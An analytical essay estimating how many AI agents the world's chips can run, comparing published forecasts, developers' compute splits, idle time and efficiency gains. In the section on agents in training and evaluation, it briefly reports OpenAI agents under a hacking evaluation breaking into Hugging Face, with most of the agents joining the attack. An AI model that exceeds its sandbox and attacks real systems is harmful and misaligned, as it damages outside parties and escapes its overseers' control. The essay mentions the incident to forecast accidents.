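In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. Training it takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky expresses this as several hundred million copies running for a year each.

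The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies. If it took 100 days, the chips must be faster and could run over a billion.

These numbers are so large because training processes an enormous amount of text in a few months. In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, did the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4. His figures correspond to a model with 500 billion parameters that learned from 10 trillion tokens in 115 days, or about a million tokens a second. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, so the same chips could run it at 3 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 300,000 copies.

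Forecasts for later models depend on how quickly the computing needed per token grows. Davidson assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. Training then takes 100 times as much computing and each token takes ten times as much, so the number of copies grows tenfold, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed in 2024 that efficiency gains would keep computing per token flat, so that the number of copies would grow as fast as computing power. He expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

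Davidson and Karnofsky consider only arithmetic in their calculations, which is the main limit in training. For agents, memory or bandwidth usually runs out first, so a training cluster would probably run far fewer long-context agents than their figures suggest.

A more basic objection is that one training cluster holds only part of the world's chips. A company whose agents could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid most other customers for cloud providers' chips. If two companies had such agents, the chips would run agents whichever company outbid the other. Cold Takes likewise predicts that the AIs' earnings will pay for more hardware, which could quickly bring the number of AIs into the billions.

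The training cluster is a sensible basis for estimating agent-hours in the first months after a breakthrough, or when a government keeps a model on its own machines to prevent theft. It is too narrow a basis for a limit on the whole economy. Epoch AI found that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the top frontier developers, so counting one developer's chips leaves out most of the supply.

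### Comparing chips with a brain

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could perform about 10^25 operations a day to run its models. That is about 1.16 × 10^20 a second. Dividing by 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch rounds to 100,000.

The brain figure is a poor guide to how much computation language models need, because that depends on their own size and design. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and it equates human thinking to about 8 tokens a second. GPT-5 could match that pace with 0.8 to 5 trillion operations a second. The brain figure is 200 to 1,200 times higher. GPT-5's tokens may be worth less than a person's thoughts, but the brain figure can't be used to measure the difference.

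The brain figure is also very uncertain. Karnofsky's 10^14 would raise the count for OpenAI from 100,000 to over a million.

### Counting tokens

Epoch mentioned the brain method only for comparison. Its own estimate divides the tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the tokens needed for a human workday.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily token volume in two ways. The first was based on hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT handled some 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' software added a quarter as many tokens, for a total of about 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

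The number of tokens in a workday is harder to estimate. Epoch's figure of 240,000 tokens for eight hours of human thinking gives 80 million workers, but it assumes GPT-5 needs the same number of tokens as a person to do the same work. GPT-5's token use on hour-long software tasks implies 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

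The "tens of millions of workers" also mentioned in the article are human workers whose jobs AI could affect. Epoch suggests that AI's low cost could have this effect even with only 7 million digital workers, if AI could automate a good share of the economy's tasks.

Epoch describes the brain-based estimate as around 500 times smaller than its own token-based estimate, but the two figures, 100,000 and 7 million, differ by a factor of only 70. Part of that gap arises because the brain method counts minds running around the clock, while the token method counts eight-hour workdays. At three shifts a day, 116,000 minds would equal about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million.

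The estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day equals 220 million a second, enough for about 7 million agent sessions writing nonstop at 30 tokens a second. The match with 7 million workers is a coincidence. The conversion doesn't account for the longer contexts of coding agents, which would lower the number of sessions.

### More agents or faster agents

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could run about 1 million copies of a superhuman AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The copies would use 6% of the company's computing power, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. They are agents in the usual sense, since many of them share one set of weights.

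The headline forecast is a million agents at 50 times human speed, which would think as much as 50 million people in the same time. Dean's quarterly table has 600,000 agents at 430 tokens a second in late 2027, which is about 40% as many tokens as in the headline forecast.

The company could also choose between more agents and faster ones. Dean illustrates this with 1,000 hypothetical inference chips running a model whose weights take up 5 TB. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB a second.

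| | Many slow agents | Few fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Agents sharing each set | 440 | 10 |
| Data read for each new token | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Speed of each agent | 45 tokens a second | 1,350 tokens a second |
| **Agents on 1,000 chips** | **440,000** | **1,000** |
| Total output | 20 million tokens a second | 1.35 million tokens a second |

Making each agent 30 times faster reduces the number of agents by a factor of 440, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. When only ten agents share the weights, the chips use nearly all their bandwidth rereading those weights.

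Two of Dean's assumptions err in opposite directions. Dean gives each agent 25 GB of cache for 20,000 tokens. That is 1.25 MB per token, over 30 times the earlier estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a smaller cache would allow many more agents. But Dean also assumes chips reach their full rated bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted a similar calculation to 111 test runs of a real model, the effective bandwidth was about 30% of the rating. At that efficiency, the slow agents would generate about 14 tokens a second instead of 45.

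Multiplying agents by speed gives a total amount of thinking, but the value of that total depends on the task. Ten slow agents can answer ten customers as well as one fast agent can, but they may be much less useful on a single hard problem. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from experiments that additional agents help solve many problems faster, but that their benefit on harder problems often diminishes very quickly.

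Generating tokens faster also doesn't speed up an agent's work by the same factor, because the tools it uses don't run any faster. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, going from 30 to 430 tokens a second would make generation 14 times faster but shorten a typical step only from about 19 seconds to 5.

### Estimates for the world's chips

Milkweed's *Compute as People* starts from the price of work. In tests by the research group METR, about $80 of model use at list prices replaced 13 hours of human labor, which works out to about $6 an hour. Milkweed takes this to be half the cost of running an H100 for an hour, so each H100 does two hours of expert work per hour. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 would then do 8 million hours of work every hour.

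Milkweed compares its total of 8 million AI workers with 1 billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add about 1% to the workforce. But the chips run around the clock, so they would match 4.2 times as many full-time workers, about 34 million, or 3.4%. The result also depends heavily on the assumed price of $12 for an H100-hour. At $4, an hour of labor would take 1.5 H100-hours, and the total would fall from 8 million to 2.7 million. Accounting for the sellers' profit margins would raise the total, because the computing costs them less than the list price.

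*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, from early 2026, estimates how many agents could run at once if each wrote 100 tokens a second. It assumes that the world has 6 million H200-equivalents and uses 60% of them for inference, enough to fill 450,000 eight-chip servers. Each server produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak and half that on average, which is enough for 15 agents, so all the servers together could run about 6.8 million. The article assumes that processing input takes almost no compute, which makes the result too high for agents with long contexts.

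On the other hand, its chip count looks too low. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so with 15 million chips, the same method gives 17 million agents.

The article also projects 72 billion digital employees by 2035. Its table shows 60 times as many GPUs and models that are 52 times as efficient, which together would account for only about 21 billion. The rest must come from improvements that the table doesn't list, such as faster chips.

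Dividing Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of token output by the minimum speed of 35 tokens a second gives up to 570 million agents with 8,000 tokens of input, 170 million with 25,000, and 14 million with 128,000. The estimate covers 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s, which had about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Date | Hardware | Unit | Assumed speed | Result |
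|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | 2022 | One future training cluster | One copy running for a year | Human | Several hundred million |
| Davidson | 2023 | GPT-4's training cluster | Copy of GPT-4 | 10 tokens/s | 300,000 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | One developer's future chips | Human-equivalent | Human, later 10 times faster | Perhaps 100 million |
| Amodei | First made in 2024 | One training cluster, about 2027 | Copy | 10–100 times human | Millions |
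| Dean | April 2025 | 6% of one company's chips, late 2027 | Copy | 50 times human | 1 million |
| Milkweed | 2025 | 4 million H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | Hour of expert labor per hour | Not needed | 8 million |
| Epoch AI, brain method | October 2025 | OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference | Human brain | Human | 100,000 |
| Epoch AI, token method | October 2025 | Same | Human workday | Not needed | 7 million |
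| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | Early 2026 | 3.6 million H200-equivalents worldwide | Agent | 100 tokens/s | 6.8 million |
| Epoch AI, converted from tokens | May 2026 | 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s | Agent writing nonstop | 35 tokens/s | 14–570 million |
| Li, for Epoch AI | October 2026 | Chips shipped 2025–2027 | Concurrent agent | Probably 30 tokens/s for DeepSeek | 33–171 million frontier, 1.9 billion DeepSeek |

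Three of the results lie between 6.8 and 8 million workers, but they come from very different chip stocks and numbers of workers per chip. The token method gets 7 million workers from one company's chips, or about 15 per H100-equivalent. Milkweed and the digital-employee article get about two per chip from much larger stocks.

### Two estimates on a common basis

Dean estimates 600,000 agents in late 2027, while the digital-employee article estimates 6.8 million in early 2026, a difference of a factor of 11. Both sources state the speed and chips they assume, so readers can convert one estimate into the other.

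| | Dean | Digital employees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 600,000 at 430 tokens/s | 6.8 million at 100 tokens/s | 11-fold |
| Both at 100 tokens/s | 2.6 million | 6.8 million | 2.6-fold |
| Both also with the same total bandwidth | 6.2 million | 6.8 million | 1.1-fold |

Two conversions together close almost the whole gap. The first keeps Dean's total output the same and divides it among slower agents. The second scales up Dean's 10,000 inference chips by a factor of 2.4 to match the total bandwidth of 3.6 million H200s.

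Some of this agreement is luck. More agents can share each read of the weights when they run more slowly, so Dean's chips could probably run more than 2.6 million slower agents. The two sources also assume different models and efficiencies. Scaling by arithmetic speed instead of bandwidth would put Dean's estimate at 9.3 million agents, 1.4 times the article's figure. Even so, the original gap came mostly from the choice of agent speed and hardware.

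### Differences of definition and of fact

Whether to count one company's chips or the world's depends on the question, so better data can't settle it. One company's chips matter for how fast that company could automate its own research, while an economy-wide limit on agent-hours depends on the world's chips. Whether to count agents, round-the-clock minds or full-time workers is also a matter of definition, and that choice changes the estimate by a factor of three to four. The chosen speed can change it by a factor of hundreds, as Dean's example shows.

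The size of the chip stock is a matter of fact, so the 6 million and 15 million chips assumed for early 2026 can't both be right. The memory and computing an agent needs are also matters of fact, though they vary with the model and the length of its context.

The hardest factual question is how many tokens replace a day of human work. Epoch's values run from 240,000 to 8 million, a 33-fold range, and the true number varies by task. This number affects only estimates expressed as human-worker equivalents, so we can calculate a limit on agent-hours without it.

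## Other uses that compete for the same chips

The available ceiling depends on s, the share of chips that run agents, and u, the fraction of time those chips are in use. Agents compete for chips with several other kinds of work:

- Training a new model can occupy thousands of chips for months. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s.
- Researchers run experiments to test ideas for future models. At OpenAI in 2024, these took more compute than the final training runs.
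- Chatbots answer people's questions.
- Other models generate images and video.
- Recommendation systems choose the posts and advertisements that people see on large platforms. Meta's are large models too, and the company runs them on AI chips.

### Who uses the chips

The five developers best known for agents probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of it. Cloud companies may have used up to another 5% to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. The frontier labs inside Google and Meta used roughly 15%.

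OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to uses outside their frontier labs. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute in 2025 went to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and sells access to Google's Gemini models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, used about 46% of Google's working AI chips, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%.

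Recommendation systems are the main competing use of Meta's chips. Industry analysts estimated in mid-2025 that they took 50% to 60% of the company's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab gets a little over half, but its interval runs from 33% to 81%, so the estimate is little better than an informed guess.

The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller developers, companies that host open-weight models, and models for fields such as biology and robotics. The share of it that runs agents is unknown.

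OpenAI and Anthropic will probably use a larger share of the world's compute by 2027. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data center capacity will grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI gives an illustration, not a formal projection, in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach about 36% after two years, at the end of 2027, and around 80% after five, so they can't keep outgrowing the industry at that rate for long.

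### How developers divide their compute

A developer's total compute says little about s without the split between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training.

The newest detailed figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before its planned stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of that spending went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to serving free users. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for at most 44%.

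The latest figures for OpenAI are older. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports a roughly even split between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D took more in 2024. The split may have changed since then, because OpenAI's spending surged in the second half of 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Newest split | Period |
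|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | About half R&D, half inference | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | R&D perhaps around 1 million H100-equivalents, on weak evidence | End of 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | At least 66% R&D and internal use, at most 34% customers and free users | First half of 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | No estimate | |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | No estimate | |

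Anthropic's percentages are shares of spending. The company rents several kinds of chips at different prices, so its shares of computing power may differ somewhat.

The prospectus also makes Li's range for Claude Fable 5 more plausible. In the worked example, that range required a profit margin of 84% to 91% at list prices. Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, well above the earlier estimate of 73%. Its margin at list prices should be even higher, because discounts reduce the revenue it actually receives.

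Asianet Newsable's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand* (2026) reports that Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, puts inference at about 60% of the AI market. AMD sells inference chips, so the figure deserves some caution. Inference also includes chat, video and recommendations, so agents' share must be smaller.

OpenRouter's traffic gives some idea of how much inference compute goes to uses other than agents. Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026 agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the service and people used 1.4 trillion, not counting a mixed category. Agents therefore used 84% of the tokens in the two clear categories. But over 85% of the agents' tokens came from the cache and needed little new computation. Without the cached tokens, agents used about 1.1 trillion, or 44% of the remaining total if none of the people's tokens came from the cache.

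The agents' share of the hardware is probably between 44% and 84%, because cached tokens still take up memory and bandwidth. The share may be lower across the industry, since OpenRouter's data doesn't include people who use ChatGPT directly.

### Agents inside training and evaluation

Some of the compute counted as R&D also runs agents. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt a task, scores the result, and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behavior more likely. Training a coding agent this way requires many sessions, each with its own files and tools. Each session counts as an agent in the sense used here, even though no customer requested the work.

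The sessions in which agents generate attempts can take up much of a training run. Adjusting the parameters takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as generating the attempts, but chips run well below their peak speed when they generate one token at a time. Suppose chips reach 10% of their peak speed while generating and 40% while adjusting. Generating then takes 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 units of time for every 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 units of adjusting, so agents use about 57% of the run's chip time.

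However, most R&D compute may not go to this kind of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text, and no agents run. If reinforcement learning on agent tasks took 30% of a developer's R&D compute, the sessions would use about 17%. The 30% is a guess because developers rarely publish this breakdown.

Developers' own employees use agents too. In Anthropic's accounts, that use falls under R&D along with training.

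Developers also run agents in evaluations, which test what a model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Even if all 1,200 had run nonstop for the three days of the attack, they would have run for only 86,400 agent-hours, about 16 seconds of output from a one-gigawatt data center running 20 million agents.

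A forecast of accidents therefore has to include agent-hours from training and evaluation, but it shouldn't give them the same error rate as customers' agent-hours. Most training sessions run in sandboxes, where a mistake such as deleting the wrong files does no harm outside. In a hacking test, the agents are trying to break into systems, so a flaw in the sandbox can make an hour of testing far more dangerous than an hour of office work. The expected number of accidents is then

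**E[accidents] = customer agent-hours × their accident rate + R&D agent-hours × their accident rate**

### Time when the chips are not in use

Data on u are scarcer than data on s. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover the chips available to a developer but don't account for the time those chips sit idle. The main causes of idle time are fairly clear, but the amount of idle time attributed to each is mostly assumed.

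The daily cycle of demand is probably the largest factor in how many chips are free for other uses. In late March 2026 Anthropic tightened its usage limits for the hours between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. In those hours it is morning or early afternoon on the US East Coast and afternoon or early evening in Western Europe. They make up only 30 of the week's 168 hours, so a company with enough chips for everyone during them would have some to spare for much of the rest of the week.

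Operators also need spare capacity for failures. A company with ten equal data centers that wants to survive the loss of one can fill each to only 90%. Anthropic's service for software developers was unavailable for about 1% of the 90 days to April 8, or roughly 23 hours. Software companies often promise customers 99.99% availability, which would allow only 13 minutes of downtime in the same period. Holding back 10% of the chips to prevent the outages would remove about ten times as many agent-hours as the outages did directly.

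Providers that guarantee speed must also keep some chips in reserve, because agents don't arrive at a steady rate. Benchmarks such as AA-AgentPerf already account for the speed each agent needs, so u should cover only unexpected surges in the number of agents.

The next table shows a hypothetical data center with room for 100 agents, where the operator keeps 10 slots free for failures and 10 for surges. Customers' agents fill the other 80 slots at the busiest time. At other times, flexible agents, whose work can wait, fill whatever customers leave free of the 80.

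| Time of day | Customers' agents | Flexible agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 busy hours | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 8 moderate hours | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 8 quiet hours | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| **Average** | **50** | **30** | **80** |

Flexible work raises u from 50% to 80%, which increases agent-hours by 60% without new chips. If the operator could stop flexible agents immediately, those agents could also use some of the 20 reserved slots. But the server would have to store or recompute the caches of any agents it stopped.

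Some jobs can wait until demand for chips is low, such as checking a large archive of documents or updating old software overnight. A programmer waiting for an answer can't move the work to 3 a.m. as easily, but companies could encourage more flexible use by charging less at quiet times.

Training and research can also use the hours when customer demand is low. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so chips that serve customers by day may run experiments at night. Those chips are busy at night but not with customers' agents. An analyst can subtract the nighttime hours from s or from u, but subtracting them from both would make the ceiling too low.

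### How prices change the shares

OpenAI's closure of its Sora video app in 2026 shows how a developer can raise s without buying chips. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that the company closed the app partly to free computing power for coding and business products. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was making "some very tough trades" because it lacked compute. Video generation could run on the same kinds of chips as coding agents, and OpenAI evidently expected the agents to be worth more.

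Recommendation systems would be harder to displace because they support very profitable businesses. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising. Epoch AI's estimates imply that its recommendation systems used about 860,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 7.5 billion chip-hours a year. If those chips brought in a tenth of the ad revenue, each would earn about $2.65 an hour. Meta would have a financial reason to give the chips up only if using them for agents paid more than that.

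Some buyers already pay more. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Epoch AI counts them as roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents, so the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, Meta's recommendation chips would need to bring in about 17% of its ad revenue to be worth keeping. That figure is an average across all of those chips. The last chips added presumably earn less than the first, so Meta might release some well before the rest.

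But a developer can also choose research over customers who are ready to pay. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, yet the share it spent on paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27% in a year. Spending on customers still more than doubled, but spending on R&D compute grew about fivefold. Anthropic apparently expected better models to earn more later than extra customers would pay now. Higher demand for agents may therefore raise s slowly, or lower it for a time if the profits pay for more training.

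### From the hardware ceiling to the available ceiling

The available ceiling is the sum of customers' agents and agents in R&D. The next table shows both as percentages of the hardware ceiling. In each case, the remaining chips run recommendations, video and other models.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that serve language models to customers | 25% | 40% | 60% | Company figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, assumed for the world |
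| Agents' share of that work | 40% | 60% | 85% | Measured token counts on OpenRouter, assumed elsewhere |
| Fraction of time in use (u) | 40% | 60% | 80% | Assumed |
| **Customers' agents** | **4%** | **14%** | **41%** | Product of the three rows above |
| Chips used for R&D | 35% | 35% | 30% | Company figures, assumed for the world |
| Part of that capacity that runs agents | 5% | 15% | 30% | Assumed |
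| **Agents in R&D** | **2%** | **5%** | **9%** | Product of the two rows above |
| **Available ceiling** | **6%** | **20%** | **50%** | Sum |

The low case assumes that the share of the world's chip capacity serving customers is about as small as Anthropic's, and that demand has sharp peaks. The high case takes Su's 60% for inference and assumes that language models use all of it, with enough flexible work to keep the chips busy at night. No single input accounts for most of the gap between the cases. Each of the three inputs for customers' agents at least doubles from low to high.

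The middle case gives the same 20% that Li and Bye assumed for paying customers, but here about a quarter of it consists of agents in R&D. A forecast based only on commercial use would omit those agents.

Applying the percentages to Li's hardware ceilings gives the following results.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier agents (from 33–171 million) | 2–10 million | 6–34 million | 16–85 million |
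| Frontier agent-hours per year | 17–86 billion | 57–290 billion | 140–750 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro agents (from 1.9 billion) | 110 million | 370 million | 950 million |

These results assume that all the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 are running. Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of Google's AI chips and 74% of Meta's were in operation at the end of 2025. If about 70% of the chips in Li's estimate were running at the end of 2027, every figure in the table would be about 30% lower.

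The frontier figures also assume that every agent uses a frontier model. At the end of 2025, more than half of the world's compute was outside the five largest developers, and much of it probably ran smaller or older models. Unless frontier developers rent most of those chips by the end of 2027, the world's compute can support fewer frontier agents than the table shows, alongside a larger number of cheaper ones.

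## How efficiency gains and heavier workloads move the ceiling

Li's range of 33 to 171 million frontier agents depends on the compute needs of 2026 models, and those needs keep changing. New chips, better software and more efficient model designs increase the number of agents each chip can serve, while larger models and longer sessions reduce it.

### New chips

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index because peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. The index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Its standard request has 262,000 tokens of cached context, which is heavy even for an agent.

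By this measure, Li found that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index keeps the workload fixed and ignores software improvements, so the growth comes from hardware alone. Each unit of peak computing power could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

The main reason is Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell chips provided 73% of the agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak computing power. Per unit of peak computing power, they could therefore serve 2.7 times as many agents as the average of all other chips. The paper gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold annual growth in its title.

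Part of the GB300's eightfold advantage over the H200 in the index comes from linking 72 chips in one rack, where they can share a copy of the model. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, imply a cache of about 33 KB per token, or 8.6 GB for 262,000 tokens. The weights take up 0.5 TB, which is 44% of the memory in a server with eight H200s but only 2% in a GB300 rack. The remaining memory can hold about nine 262,000-token caches per H200 and 33 per GB300, so memory alone would explain a factor of 3.6. Higher bandwidth, faster links and 4-bit arithmetic could account for the rest.

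With a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput that the index implied. If all chips fall short by the same proportion, the estimate of 4.6-fold growth still holds and only the estimated number of agents is too high. If newer chips fall short by more because their software is less mature, the growth estimate is too high as well.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports AA-AgentPerf results that show a much larger gap between the two chips, a factor of 41 in agents per GPU. That figure is specific to one very large model and one pair of configurations. The world's stock of chips also runs smaller models, so a factor of eight is a better guide for it.

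The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should be smaller, at about 2.2-fold by the index. Nvidia claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt when each user gets 160 tokens a second, but few operators would run most of their agents that fast. A GB300 can serve very few agents at that speed, so even a modest advantage in bandwidth can produce a huge ratio.

Li also expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the whole stock grew 4.6-fold. If every quarter's additions grow 3.3-fold over the next year, the stock will grow about 3.6-fold.

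### Better software on the same chips

Software improvements raise the ceiling by letting existing chips run more agents. If better software doubled the number of DeepSeek agents per GB300, Li's figure of 1.9 billion agents would become 3.8 billion.

Nvidia claims that updates to its serving software made the GB200 up to five times faster in four months on work that needs quick replies, according to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026). This is a vendor's best case. The 111 SemiAnalysis test runs to which Epoch AI fitted its calculation are a better guide to how much room for improvement remains. The fit implies that chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. Where bandwidth is the limit, perfect software could therefore raise output at most 3.3-fold for the same amount of data read. Some of the shortfall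 is time that chips spend exchanging data with one another, which software can only partly hide. Epoch also found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which would cap an agent at 200 tokens a second if each step produces one token. Cutting such delays matters most for quick replies, which may be why Nvidia's claimed gain is so large there.

Chunked prefill uses the hardware more fully by splitting new input into pieces and processing them while the server writes replies to other requests. Reading input mainly takes arithmetic and writing replies mainly takes memory bandwidth, so the two can overlap. Epoch AI gives idealized figures for a GB200 rack handling 869 requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Reading takes about 0.87 seconds of arithmetic and writing takes about 1.3 seconds of memory transfers, for a total of 2.17 seconds if done one after the other.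 With a steady stream of requests, overlapping them reduces this to about 1.3 seconds per batch. Agents gain less, because most of their input is already in the cache and needs no processing.

Speculative decoding saves bandwidth by generating several tokens from each read of the memory. Some newer models draft these tokens with a built-in component instead of a separate small model. Epoch AI estimates that the method triples the speed of generating output but raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up input processing.

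Memory capacity can limit the gain further. In the earlier example of a 72-GPU rack, each GPU could serve 25 agents with 100,000 tokens of context at 60 tokens a second. If each pass through memory yielded three tokens, bandwidth would support about 79 agents per GPU, but memory has room for only 56. The number of agents would rise 2.2-fold instead of threefold. At 20 tokens a second it wouldn't rise at all, because memory capacity was already the limit.

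Engineers can also store numbers in fewer bits, a method called quantization. This reduces the memory the model needs and the data the chips must move, at some risk to output quality. On a large rack, quantizing the cache helps far more than quantizing the weights. In the example, moving the weights from 8 bits to 4 frees 0.5 TB, enough for 2.5% more agents, while halving the bits in the cache doubles the number of agents. On older servers, whether a model runs at all can depend on the precision of its weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 0.8 TB in 4-bit form, which fits in the 1.13 TB of an eight-GPU H200 server, but it would need 1.6 TB in 8-bit form.

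### Cheaper model designs

Changes to the model itself also take effect on chips already installed, but only after a developer has trained the new model and customers have switched to it.

The most useful change for agents is a smaller cache. Kimi K2.6 compresses the record of each token before storing it. At the same numerical precision, it needs about 30% less cache per token than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a thirtieth as many parameters. This compression requires three to four times as much arithmetic when the model relates a new token to earlier ones, but it is usually worthwhile because the arithmetic units are mostly idle while a model generates text.

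Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, save arithmetic. Their parameters form many groups, called "experts", and each token uses only a few. Kimi K2.6 applies 32 billion of its trillion parameters to a token, so it does about 3% of the arithmetic of a model that uses all of them. It still has to keep every expert in memory. With more than about a hundred requests in a batch, nearly every expert is used, so the chips still have to read almost all the weights. Sparsity therefore raises the number of agents only when arithmetic is the limit. Its indirect benefit may be larger, since it makes very large models affordable to run.

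### Smaller models that match older large ones

Developers can often reproduce an older model's abilities in a much smaller one, for example through distillation, which trains the small model on a larger model's outputs. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score less than 18 months later for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold reduction.

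The number of agents per chip has certainly not risen 725-fold. GPQA Diamond questions are short and multiple-choice, so the cost of answering one depends mainly on how much the model computes and writes. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context also needs memory for its cache. In the example rack, a model with a tenth of the parameters but the same cache per token would leave room for only 2% more agents. Smaller models therefore increase the number of long-running agents mainly if their caches shrink too. Smaller models also make old chips more useful, since a model that takes up 50 GB leaves most of an H200 server's memory free.

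### What falling prices can and can't measure

Companies don't publish how much chip time their models need, so researchers often use prices to track efficiency. Luke Emberson and David Roodman's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), published by Epoch AI, identifies the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, accounting for the number of tokens each model used. Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) also measures the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) instead builds a price index from the list prices of all the models on sale, adjusted for their capability.

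| Study | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a benchmark score, since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, per token | List price at constant capability, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (about 40%) |
| Zhu, per task | List price of the output tokens needed for a fixed set of tasks | No fall established |

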